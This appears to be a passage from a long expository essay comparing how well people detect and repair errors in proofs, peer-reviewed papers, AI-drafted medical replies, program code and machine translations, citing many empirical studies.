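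But early stopping can't explain all the missed errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who were willing to see the paper published. Early stopping would have produced the reverse, since the second group had found no fatal flaw to stop at. For each paper, over 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the biased assignment of patients, compared with less than 40 percent of the others. Reviewers who recommended publishing a paper with nine major errors had probably missed most of them.

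Peer reviewers also give only a critique and leave the repair to the author, so the trials measured d but not r.

### Judging whether a proof is valid

A mathematical proof is a good test of detection because a single invalid step ruins it, however convincing the rest may be. Annie and John Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four arguments that other students had written to prove that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number. Only one was a valid proof. At first, the undergraduates judged 46 percent of the arguments correctly, about as well as if they had guessed. During the interview they reread the arguments, explained their reasoning and answered questions. By the end, without any teaching, they judged 81 percent correctly. Much of their initial failure therefore came from how they read rather than from a lack of knowledge.

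Lara Alcock and Keith Weber (2005) asked 13 undergraduates to judge an argument that √n grows without limit as n increases. The argument correctly shows that √n is always smaller than √(n + 1), so the sequence keeps rising. It then concludes that the sequence must grow without limit, which doesn't follow. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ... also keeps rising but never reaches 1.

Six of the students rejected the proof, but only two gave a mathematically sound reason. When the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the ones before it, most of the students said it did not. They knew enough to recognize the flaw, but they needed someone to show them where to look.

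The proof also shows the difference between detecting an error and repairing it. Its conclusion is true, so a student who only asks whether she believes the result will find nothing wrong. To repair the proof, she has to show that √n eventually exceeds any number M, which it does once n is greater than M². A student who knows that a rising sequence can level off can reject the last step even if she doesn't think of using M².

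Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates spent relatively more time looking at the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, as a reader would to check whether one line follows from another. But the mathematicians did not always agree on which proofs were valid.

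These studies don't show how well the same students could have written the proofs. Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles (2000) came closer to that comparison in a survey of 2,459 high-achieving students aged 14 and 15 in England and Wales. In their own proofs, most students relied on examples, such as adding a few pairs of even numbers to show that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Yet most knew that examples have limits as proof, so they could see a flaw in their own kind of argument without being able to write a better one.

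Osano describes a pessimistic view of mathematics education, which holds that students can't critique a proof they could not have constructed, or find an error in a derivation whose correct form they never learned. The survey is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the students recognized that checking examples was not enough. But this is a single, general flaw that teachers warn about, so the survey doesn't show how well the students would find an unfamiliar error in the middle of a long derivation.

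### The gap in Wiles's proof

Even for an expert, detecting a flaw can be much easier than repairing it. In June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, was one of the referees of the manuscript, which was about 200 pages long. He had already attended a lecture course in which Wiles went through part of the argument, and neither of them had noticed a problem then.

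That summer, Katz read his share of the manuscript line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but in August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer. The proof needed a limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and Wiles's method did not establish one.

Katz had detected and located the flaw, and Wiles came to understand what was missing, but for about a year nobody could supply it. Wiles tried to repair the method, working with his former student Richard Taylor from early 1994. In September 1994 Wiles realized that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work if he combined it with ideas from the failed one. The completed proof, published in two papers in 1995, replaced the faulty part of the argument instead of patching it.

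At that point, Katz had found the flaw, but no one had repaired it. Katz was an expert, so the case doesn't show what a less skilled reader could have found. But his method did not require him to know how to fill the gap. He asked the author to explain every step he couldn't follow, until he reached one the author couldn't explain.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

Doctors in many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor is supposed to read each draft, correct it and send it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 practicing primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, and four of the replies contained errors.

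Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

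At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each draft without fixing its error.

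These doctors could have written the replies themselves, since answering such messages is part of their job. They failed to notice the dangers, but a primary-care doctor knows to tell a patient to seek urgent care once someone points out the signs of a blood clot or diabetic ketoacidosis. The simulation did not include doctors who wrote replies without a draft, so it can't show how many of the same dangers they would have overlooked on their own.

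The doctors' corrections still helped. Before correction, 14 of the 18 drafts (78 percent) were free of the errors. If the doctors spoiled none of these, their edits raised the number to about 15.3 (85 percent), which would pass the draft test. Some of the remaining errors could have killed a patient.

The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts both had an *omission*, a flaw that may not be visible in the output because it consists of something missing. If advice about stomach viruses is accurate and well written, a doctor who reads only the draft will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, she has to reread the patient's message and decide what the reply should contain, which is much of the work of writing it. Only 5 of the 20 doctors caught the missed ketoacidosis.

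Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. Most drafts contained no error, and people pay less attention to a machine's work when it is usually right. In a survey after the task, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

More careful checking takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how a team analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. A doctor who finds that correcting drafts takes too long can write the replies herself, but someone doing a repair-only task doesn't have that choice.

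### Do people know how well they check?

People who know they are bad at checking some kind of work can ask for help. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill often don't know it, because doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether it was done well. If this were true of every task, people could find few flaws in work beyond their own ability, and repair-only tasks would be rare.

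Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humor, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how they ranked against other students. On average, those who scored in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. The best students slightly underestimated their rank.

Statistical critics replied that this pattern can appear even if weak students are no worse than strong ones at judging themselves. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is about 12.5, overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while the top quarter, whose average is about 87.5, underestimate themselves by 22.5. The graph looks like Kruger and Dunning's, even though every student has the same lack of insight. Chance strengthens the pattern, because students who guess unluckily on the test are more likely to land in the bottom quarter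 than their ability warrants.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed the intelligence scores and self-estimates of 929 people with methods designed to avoid these problems. They found little sign that low scorers were worse at estimating their own ability. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested several thousand people on grammar and logic, and found evidence that weak performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right. The original graph exaggerates the effect, but there may still be a smaller one.

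In a less famous part of the 1999 study that is more relevant to correction, Kruger and Dunning invited some of the students back to grade grammar tests that others had taken. The students with the lowest scores were also the worst graders. The statistical criticism of the self-estimates doesn't explain this result. But students taking the test already had to judge whether part of a sentence was correct and, if not, choose a better version, so taking the test and grading it were nearly the same task. Writing a program and noticing that it crashes are much less alike, so the result can't be extended to all work.

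More recent evidence comes from people who use AI to solve problems. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 participants each time. Participants solved four mathematical problems and could consult ChatGPT. Those who consulted it also reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

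Accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem, a simple percentage, to 48 percent on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. On the hardest problem, about 82 percent of those asked believed their solution was correct, and about 68 percent thought they could prove it. The participants knew they could not check everything they believed, but they still overestimated how much they could check.

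The samples were small, and there was no control group working without AI. The accuracy figures cover all submitted answers, but only the people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof. The 34-point difference between belief and accuracy may therefore come partly from comparing different groups of people.

If the overconfidence is real, it weakens Osano's proposed rule that students should delegate to an AI only as much as they can independently verify. Students who think they can prove a wrong answer will follow the rule in good faith and still delegate too much.

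## Code review and debugging

People who correct programs have an advantage over proofreaders and peer reviewers because they can run what they are checking. If a program crashes or prints the wrong total, they know it has a fault without reading the code. *Debugging* means finding the cause of a known failure and removing it. In *code review*, a programmer reads a change to a program that a colleague or an AI has proposed and decides whether to accept it. Often nothing has failed yet, so the reviewer has to find any faults by reading.

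### Beginners fix most of the bugs they find

Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, gave 21 students at seven colleges and universities one program to write and another to debug. The students were in their second programming course, and the bugs were typical of the first. They found 70 percent of the bugs and fixed 97 percent of those they found, so

c = 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 0.68.

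About 32 of every 100 bugs remained, including 30 that the students never found and 2 that they found but didn't fix. Fixing every bug they found would have raised the correction rate only to 0.70, while finding every bug and fixing the same share of those found would have raised it to 0.97. Students in *Debugging From the Student Perspective* also reported that finding bugs is harder than fixing them.

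The 97 percent figure probably overstates how well the students could have fixed the bugs they missed. A student who finds a bug in a short program has usually located the faulty line and understood what is wrong with it, which is most of the work of fixing it. The bugs she finds are also likely to be the ones she understands best. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that the students had the most trouble with faults such as arithmetic errors and incorrect loop conditions. The van program's fault was an incorrect loop condition.

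Beginners can struggle to supply a missing line of code even when they know where it goes and what the program is for. For *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (2004), Lister, Adams and colleagues gave a multiple-choice test to students in seven countries. One question gave a program for counting the pairs of numbers in a list that are in the wrong order, with only one instruction missing. Students had to choose, from four options, the instruction that sets where an inner loop starts and stops. The loop should start just after the current number and run to the end of the list. Only 51 percent chose correctly, when guessing would have given 25 percent, and the most popular wrong answers stopped the loop one number too early. Most of the students were in or just past their first semester of programming, so they had less experience than those Fitzgerald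 and colleagues tested.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found little sign that people could debug programs they could not have written. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, by the standards of beginners, but some of the good programmers debugged poorly. In this small sample, debugging looked like a further skill that some programmers had yet to learn.

Beginners are so bad at writing programs, however, that even a modest ability to debug might exceed their ability to write. In *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, 216 students who had taken one or two programming courses tried to write a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. They averaged 22.89 out of 110 points (21 percent). One teacher explained how to evaluate expressions before setting the problem, and that class did no better.

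The gap between this 21 percent and the correction rate of 68 percent isn't evidence that beginners repair programs three times as well as they write them. The two figures come from different students doing different tasks, and a score that gives points for a partly working program isn't comparable to a share of bugs removed. Lister and colleagues designed their test to find out whether students who write so badly can at least read programs. Of the 556 students who answered all twelve questions, 23 percent got four or fewer right, where guessing would give three on average. Some beginners can barely follow a short program and are unlikely to be able to correct one.

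### Planted bugs and natural bugs

A larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), recorded beginners repairing code that an AI had written. It covered 917 students in a first course on C programming at the University of Auckland. For each of up to five small tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, a student described in English what the program should do, GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and the student ran it against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student saw the failure and could edit the code or send the model a new prompt. The data cover 2,636 sessions, each of them one student's work on one task.

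The model often solved these tasks correctly, which would have left students nothing to repair. So when its code passed the tests, the platform prompted the model to add a realistic bug and showed the student the first version that compiled but failed the tests. One planted bug made the program count each negative number twice. Another made a loop over the rows of a grid run one step too far, as in the van program. If the model's original code failed the tests, the student saw it unchanged. The researchers call the bugs in that code *natural*.

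The results for the first bug in each session were:

| | Natural bug | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Students who edited the code | 45% | 68% |
| Success after editing | 63% | 92% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |
| Students who sent a new prompt | 52% | 31% |
| Success after a new prompt | 43% | 88% |

An edit counted as a success if the student got the code to pass the tests before sending another prompt, so students could try more than once. On average, students who edited ran their code 1.5 times after a planted bug and 2.2 times after a natural one. A new prompt counted as a success if the model's next answer, before the platform planted another bug in it, passed the tests.

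The platform in Pădurean and colleagues' study planted bugs only in code that already worked, so a student could always fix the program by undoing the change, which was usually small. The researchers do not claim that planting a bug makes it easier to fix, but a natural bug isn't guaranteed to have such a simple fix. It may be like the Sudoku grid with forty wrong cells, where fixing the draft means solving much of the puzzle again. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that some AI-written code contains so many wrong statements that small edits can hardly fix it.

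The students who saw planted bugs also started from a better position. A student saw one only after her prompt had produced correct code, so she had already described the task well. Students who saw natural bugs often had not done so, and many were repairing their own instructions as well as the model's code. The researchers classified a sample of the prompts that students sent after a natural bug at the start of a session, and found that 31 percent mainly changed the function's signature (its name and the inputs it expects) and 28 percent mainly added to the description of the task.

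The natural and planted bugs also came from different mixes of tasks. Students completed the hardest task, adding binary numbers, in only 51 percent of sessions. That task accounted for about 16 percent of the natural bugs in the table but less than 1 percent of the planted ones. The task mix can't explain the whole difference in success rates, because the rates also differed within each of the other four tasks.

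None of these students had to detect that something was wrong, because they saw a test fail and their instructors had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes. The 92 percent therefore measures how well the students who chose to edit could find and fix a small fault in a short program once they knew it was there.

The students could hardly fail the draft test because every draft in the table was already wrong. Their edits could not lower the number of correct programs, and any successful fix raised it. In ordinary use, some drafts are right, and a person may break them by editing.

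The study can't show whether the students passed the attempt test, because nobody wrote the same programs from scratch. After a few weeks of the course, many students could perhaps have written a program to count the negative numbers in a list without help. The tasks could therefore have been repair-only for some students and ordinary editing for others.

### When professionals repair real bugs

A twenty-line classroom program contains little else that a repair could break. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) examines repair in larger programs. Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher worked on 27 real bugs in find and grep, two widely used programs with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. For each bug, they received a short report and a test that the bug caused to fail. They had to name the faulty lines, explain the cause and write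 a *patch*, a change that fixes the bug.

One of the bugs was in find, which searches for files. A user who typed "-2" to ask for files less than two days old got only files exactly two days old. The code that read the "-2" moved a pointer past the minus sign and never moved it back, so the next part of the program read a plain "2". Several patches fixed this by moving the pointer back every time. An incorrect patch moved it back only for a minus sign. This passed the test, but a user who typed "+2" to ask for older files still got the wrong ones.

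The participants submitted 290 patches, of which 282 (97 percent) passed the test they had been given. But the researchers reviewed the patches and judged only 182 (63 percent) to be correct. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, and 22 fixed only part of the bug. Another 19 hid the symptom, for example by deleting a check that was failing, and 7 changed something that the programmer should have left alone, such as a library written by someone else.

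The participants usually understood the bug. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same explanation of a fault, and they spent 32 minutes on the diagnosis and 16 on the patch. Yet more than a third of their patches were wrong. The high repair rate that Fitzgerald and colleagues found among students therefore doesn't carry over to large programs, where a change in one place can affect code the person has never read. About one patch in five introduced a new flaw of this kind. These flaws add to n, the number of flaws the corrector contributes.

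A test that fails before a patch and passes afterwards is weak evidence that the patch is right, because it covers only one case and the programmer was working to make that case pass. Running many other tests can reveal some of the faults the patch introduced. But people can write such tests only for behavior they know to expect, and someone who could not have written the program may not know what else it should do.

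A bug can be hard to diagnose even when the fix is small. Participants rated four of the 27 bugs as very difficult to diagnose, and the original developers had fixed three of those by changing a single line in each. In one case the program crashed far from where it had corrupted its own memory, so the crash gave little clue to the cause.

The researchers had first tried the experiment on five graduate students who rated their C skills as advanced or expert. In seven hours, the students submitted five patches in total. Each professional took about 21.5 hours for all 27 bugs, or less than an hour per bug. The students had the same kind of bug reports and failing tests, so knowing that a program was wrong and having an example of the failure was not enough for people with less experience.

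An experienced C programmer could presumably write a program like find, given enough time, so these bugs are not examples of work the professionals could fix but not do themselves. Having a draft saved them time, since repairing someone else's program for an hour is much quicker than writing 17,000 lines.

### Faults that no test reveals

An omission in a program can be obvious to someone who knows what the output should look like. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) asked 16 programmers to debug a program that prints a sales report. In one version, Vessey had deleted the line that tells the program it has finished handling a change of branch, so the report repeated the branch number on row after row instead of printing it once. Each programmer received the faulty report and a correct one, and could see the error by comparing them, although nothing in the code showed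 that a line was missing. They still had to work out which part of the program controlled the branch number, and Vessey suggests that the more expert programmers did this by first forming a picture of the whole system.

Someone reviewing new code rarely has a correct version to compare it with. A program with a security hole usually still does everything its users ask of it, so running it normally doesn't reveal the hole. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes, no developer found all seven, and more experienced developers did not always do better.

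In another experiment, 146 people reviewed code that accepted data from users without checking it properly. Attackers can exploit this common omission by entering something the programmer never expected. Reviewers were more likely to notice the fault if the code made a possible attack visible. Many who missed it at first found it after the researchers warned them about it, but 60 of the 146 (41 percent) still could not find it.

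The reviewers who needed only a warning knew enough to find the problem but had not been looking for it, like the mathematics students who saw the invalid step in a proof once an interviewer pointed to it. A failing test gives a programmer roughly the same kind of warning. The other 60 reviewers knew that something was wrong and still could not locate it. Some of them probably lacked the knowledge. Developers surveyed about security in code review said that they lack security training, and most companies expect them to check for security problems without training them to do so.

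In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed code that came with a suggested revision, which was sometimes incorrect. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This matters for people who tell an AI what to fix and then have to judge its repair, because they are most likely to need the AI's help when the code is complex. Other experiments have found that reviewers are more effective when the change is small.

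The type of fault matters as well. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review the code. They left out bugs that make a program crash, because reviewers would have found them too easily, and planted subtler problems such as duplicated code, descriptions that didn't match the code, and logic errors. When the developers started from an AI's review, they found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

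#### What reviewers comment on

Most comments in everyday code review concern how easy the code will be to understand and change later. A study by Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius, cited by Tufano and colleagues, found that 77 percent of the issues reviewers identified were of this kind, while 23 percent concerned what the program did. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which 15 percent of the changes resulting from review affected how the program worked.

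These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained. Reviewers may comment mostly on names and structure because programmers have already removed most of the functional faults by testing. Confusing names may also be easier to spot, since a reviewer has to work out what a program will do before seeing that it will do the wrong thing. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, a long list of comments is poor evidence that a reviewer has checked whether the code works.

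People who could not have written the code can correct some of these comments. For example, a person who knows that a delivery company counts Sunday as a working day can correct a comment in which Sunday is wrongly listed as a day off. The correction will help the next programmer but will not change how the program runs.

### People reviewing AI-written code

Programmers report that they check AI-written code more strictly than code from colleagues. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about *pull requests*, which are proposed changes awaiting approval. When doubts remained about a change, 44 percent said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19 percent if a person had. They also trusted tests less for AI-written changes, where 55 percent counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient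 evidence, compared with 29 percent for human-written ones.

Respondents were also more likely to say that they would rewrite part of an AI's code themselves to check its logic. This may be effective, but it requires the ability to write the code, so a person who can only repair the code could do it only for small pieces. She might also have trouble reasoning through the critical cases, since she has to know which ones they are.

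The survey relied on self-reports, but Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some of it was labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled code longer, by up to 60 percent for the more complex parts. But the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of how closely participants were reading, stayed about the same. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria.

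The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Two other experiments had conflicting results on whether labelling code as AI-written improves people's work. In the experiment with 385 participants, telling reviewers that a suggested revision came from an AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. But in *A Study on Developer Behaviors*, a laboratory experiment with 28 students, those who knew that an AI had written the code put more effort into checking it and, according to Rahman and colleagues, performed better. The results may differ because the students had to make the code work, so they couldn't stop when it looked plausible, while the reviewers only had to approve or reject it.

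Most AI-written code changes receive no repair, and may need none. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, written by AI agents that can change a program largely on their own. Project maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of them, most without revision. Most human-written changes were also accepted unrevised. When maintainers did ask for revisions, AI-written and human-written changes needed about the same number. Maintainers usually rejected an agent's work for reasons such as its size or because someone else had already made the change, and less often because the code was faulty.

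A count of accepted changes can't distinguish correct code from code whose flaws the reviewer missed. Checking whether the code needs fixing later can help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this for merged changes at a company where AI-written code was outpacing the people available to check it. In the week after submitting an AI-written change, a programmer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the programmer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that these programmers were busier. Adjusting for that left a difference of 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

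This is mild evidence against the worry that reviewers let through unusually faulty AI code. However, the study could not show whether a later fix changed the same lines as the original change, and it followed each change for only two weeks. It would also miss security holes that nobody had noticed yet, which reviewers in the controlled experiments often overlooked.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 58 percent, people alone reviewed 8 percent, and both reviewed the rest. About 26 percent of the human comments on agent-written changes were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written changes. Some reviewers thus seem to be starting to tell agents what to fix instead of fixing the code themselves.

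### Which faults a non-programmer could repair

None of the experiments described here asked the same people to both write and repair the same programs, so none shows that people could repair a program they could not have written. Together, the experiments suggest that such cases are most likely when the fault shows up as the program runs, when its cause is small and local, and when the person can tell whether the repaired program behaves correctly.

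The loop in the van program has this kind of fault. Many people learning to program miss such faults when there is no crash to reveal them and no known number of days to check against, as the question about the inner loop showed.

Suppose instead that the program runs but leaves out half the streets. Its user can detect this by comparing the routes with her list of deliveries, as Vessey's programmers compared two sales reports. The cause determines whether she can fix it. If the program reads only the first page of the address file, she may spot the mistake in a single line of code. If the search for short routes discards streets under some conditions, she would have to understand the search, which she could not have written.

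It is harder for her to notice that every route is 20 percent longer than it needs to be, because nothing crashes, every street is on the list, and she has no better routes to compare. A shorter route from another program would reveal the problem, but she still wouldn't know what to change. It is just as hard for her to notice that the program lets strangers download customers' addresses, because every delivery still arrives.

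After repairing the loop, she should check more than whether the crash is gone, since her change may have broken something else. She can compare a few days of routes from before and after the change. For the van program this is quick, because she knows which streets the van has to visit and on which days.

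## Correcting translations without knowing the source language

A person who knows no Arabic can't translate a sentence of an Arabic newspaper. But if a machine gives her a rough English draft, she can notice where it makes no sense and work out what the reporter probably wrote. Translators call correcting a machine's draft *post-editing*. Post-editing by people who can't read the original is the clearest repair-only task that researchers have studied, because the editors could not translate the text themselves, whereas some participants in the programming experiments could perhaps have written the programs.

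The attempt test is easy to pass, since a few correct sentences are enough. The draft test is harder because the editor can't check her changes against the original.

### What the editors have to go on

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, gives an example from a Chinese story about an American goalkeeper called Keller. The machine's draft of one sentence began "The colombian team for the match" and ended "the united states and kai in the americas cup final performance." An editor who knew no Chinese correctly worked out that the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last of the tournament for both the United States and Keller.

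Several kinds of clue could have helped. The grammar shows that something has gone wrong, because both halves of the draft lack a verb where English needs one. The story is about a goalkeeper who may retire, which suggests whose last performance it is. Anyone who knows a little about the subject knows that a team plays against another team, so Colombia is probably the opponent. If other sentences in the document call the goalkeeper Keller, "kai" is probably Keller too. But these clues don't always lead to the right answer. Another editor with the same draft thought that the match would be the final performance for Colombia and the United States.

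The source text can help an editor a little even if they can't read it. In *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2014) showed editors the Russian text, with lines linking the Russian words to their English counterparts. If a word was inside quotation marks in the Russian but outside them in the English, the editor could move it back inside.

None of this helps when a fact appears only in the original. In one of Koehn's stories, the machine turned the Chinese spelling of the name Johndroe into "Strong zhuo". Editors wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo" and had no way to recover the real name. Numbers cause similar trouble. One story reported 243 millimeters of rain in Mumbai over two days, and some editors got the figure wrong, as did a professional translator, who wrote 243 centimeters. A reader might suspect a mistake in 243 centimeters, which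 is about eight feet, but would have no reason to question 253 millimeters.

### Arabic and Chinese news

Koehn recruited ten students at the University of Edinburgh who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese. Each edited eight short news stories, four from each language. For half the stories, they saw only the machine's draft and the original text. For the other half, the software also offered alternative translations of each phrase and suggested ways to finish a sentence.

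Judges compared each edited sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning. They applied the same standard to the work of other professional translators.

| Share of sentences judged correct | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, average | 61% | 66% |
| Editors, average | 35% | 28% |
| Highest-scoring editor | 50% | 50% |
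| Lowest-scoring editor | 23% | 12% |

The professionals' low scores show how strict the judges were. The judges rejected the headline "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead", although it differed from the approved version only in wording. Comparing the two groups is therefore more informative than looking at the percentages alone. The editors got more than half as many Arabic sentences right as the professionals did, and about two fifths as many Chinese sentences.

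One student scored 50 percent in both languages. On Arabic, three students did about as well as the weakest professional, who scored 49 percent. Each student edited only about 34 sentences per language, so these individual scores could easily be off by ten points. Koehn attributes the differences between students to general language skills, effort and knowledge of the subject.

The results also varied widely between stories. On a story about Iraqi politics, students who saw only the draft got 45 percent of the sentences right, close to the professionals' 50 percent. On one about arrests in Britain and a suspicious car, they got 10 percent right, while the professionals got 60 percent. The alternative translations made no real difference for Arabic but raised the average for Chinese from 26 to 30 percent.

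Koehn did not have the judges score the unedited drafts, so the experiment can't show whether the students passed the draft test.

### Whether the changes improve the draft

Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, gave 48 translation students a Finnish machine translation of an English newspaper article, without the English. They scored the machine translation by judging the meaning of each sentence separately from its grammar.

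The students improved on the AI's draft overall. Koponen and Salmi's counts imply that about 24 percent of the sentences had the right meaning before editing and about 40 percent afterwards, if sentences the students gave up on count as failures. The students corrected the meaning of 303 of roughly 1,080 faulty sentences (28 percent), but spoiled the meaning of 60 of the approximately 350 sentences that had been right.

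They rarely mistook a faulty sentence for a good one, marking only nine sentences with the wrong meaning as needing no correction. They gave up on another 310 as unintelligible. The machine's Finnish was so poor that its mistakes were easy to notice. Only 3 of the 120 sentences in the drafts were grammatical but had the wrong meaning.

Students could usually fix a word in the wrong form. Eleven of 12 corrected a sentence about a spider in which an adjective was wrongly plural. All 12 repaired a sentence with five errors, which was about a factory director who tried to ban mobile phones. The draft seemed to say that the phones were trying to get into the factory by themselves, but readers know that people carry them in.

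Idioms were much harder. One system translated "a decade and a half" as "quite a decade", and none of the 11 students who saw this worked out that the text meant 15 years. One response was to delete "quite a", which made the sentence more fluent but removed the only sign that something was wrong.

Editors can make a translation read better but leave it less accurate. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013) asked users of a computer-support forum to edit machine-translated posts, sometimes with the English original and sometimes without it. *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) quotes their figures for German. Without the original, editors improved the fluency of 67 percent of the segments, compared with 70 percent when they had it. But they improved the accuracy of only 43 percent, compared with 56 percent with the original, and reduced the accuracy of 28 percent.

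Nitzke also ran an experiment with 24 professional and student translators working from English into German. They wrote some translations from scratch, edited some drafts with the English beside them, and edited other drafts without it. In all three tasks, they made between 1.3 and 1.6 surface mistakes per text, such as grammar and spelling errors. Content mistakes averaged 0.30 per text when they edited with the original and 2.23 without it. More experienced translators did no better without the original than less experienced ones.

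Because the same people did all three tasks, the extra mistakes must come mainly from not having the English text. Some translators tried to reconstruct it by putting the German draft back through Google Translate. Many of the mistakes were plausible. For example, one English text said that the Sudanese government included a minister charged with crimes against humanity, but a translator who couldn't see it wrote that the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting about such crimes.

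### Russian news and a French paper

Schwartz and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had eight English speakers edit 3,003 sentences of machine-translated Russian news. One had taken two semesters of Russian years earlier, and the others knew none. They worked without dictionaries or search engines. Of their edited sentences, 63.8 percent were correct, and individual scores ranged from 44.8 to 72.0 percent.

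One of the editors scored the sentences by comparing them with professional translations, and that editor's own work received the highest score. Bilingual judges then checked the same editor's 950 sentences against the Russian and found that 63 percent conveyed the full meaning and about 88 percent conveyed all or most of it. Again, nobody scored the unedited drafts.

Part of this success came from the choice of texts. Some of the articles were originally in English, and professionals had translated them into Russian for use in tests like this one. Several editors found these easier, perhaps because the Russian versions kept the English word order. Schwartz's later paper, *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, reported that the editors had got 71 percent of the sentences right in articles first written in English, but 57 percent in those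 first written in Russian. The 57 percent is the better guide to how well such editors would do on foreign news.

In the same paper, Schwartz tested whether editors do better when they are experts on the subject. A native English speaker who knew the field but had never studied French edited translations of a French research paper on using machine translation for a literary work. Three translation systems each produced a draft, and the editor could combine parts of all three. The editor also labeled each of the 241 segments (mostly sentences, but also headings, footnotes and parts of tables) by how sure they were of the result.

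The editor was confident about 209 segments and asked for a bilingual colleague's help with the other 32. A bilingual judge rated 202 of the 209 as completely correct, which Schwartz reports as 96.5 percent. This is far better than the students did on Arabic and Chinese, and it suggests that the editor knew fairly well which segments needed help.

But Schwartz's experiment had only one editor, one document and one judge. French is also much closer to English than Arabic or Chinese is, and the drafts may already have been good. Schwartz didn't have time to have the judge rate the drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the editor improved them. It also doesn't show how much the editor's subject knowledge helped, because no editor without that knowledge worked on the same paper.

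### The missing clause

The eighth segment in the paper was one of the seven faulty ones the editor felt confident about. The French sentence states that current machine translation techniques make it possible to produce increasingly good translations. The English version was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." It omitted the clause about producing translations and described the techniques, instead of the translations, as improving.

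The clues that helped with the goalkeeper are no use here. The grammar is correct, the sentence fits an introduction to a paper on machine translation, and it contradicts nothing else in the document. Knowledge of the subject may even make the omission harder to find, because an expert knows that the techniques keep improving. Only a comparison with the French would reveal that something is missing. The doctors who edited AI replies could have reread the patient's message, but an editor who knows no French can't read the original.

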